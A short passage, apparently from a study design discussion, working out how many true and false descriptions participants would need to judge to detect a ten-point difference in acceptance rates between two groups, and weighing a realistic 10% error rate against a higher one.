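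Such a study would have to be large. If users accept 90% of true descriptions and 70% of false ones, detecting a ten-point difference in that gap between two groups would take about 500 judgements of true descriptions and 500 of false ones in each group, and more if one person's judgements tend to be alike. At a realistic error rate of 10%, getting 500 false descriptions would require 5,000 descriptions per group, or 50 for each of 100 people. A higher error rate would reduce the number of descriptions needed, but it might also make participants warier than they would be at a realistic rate.
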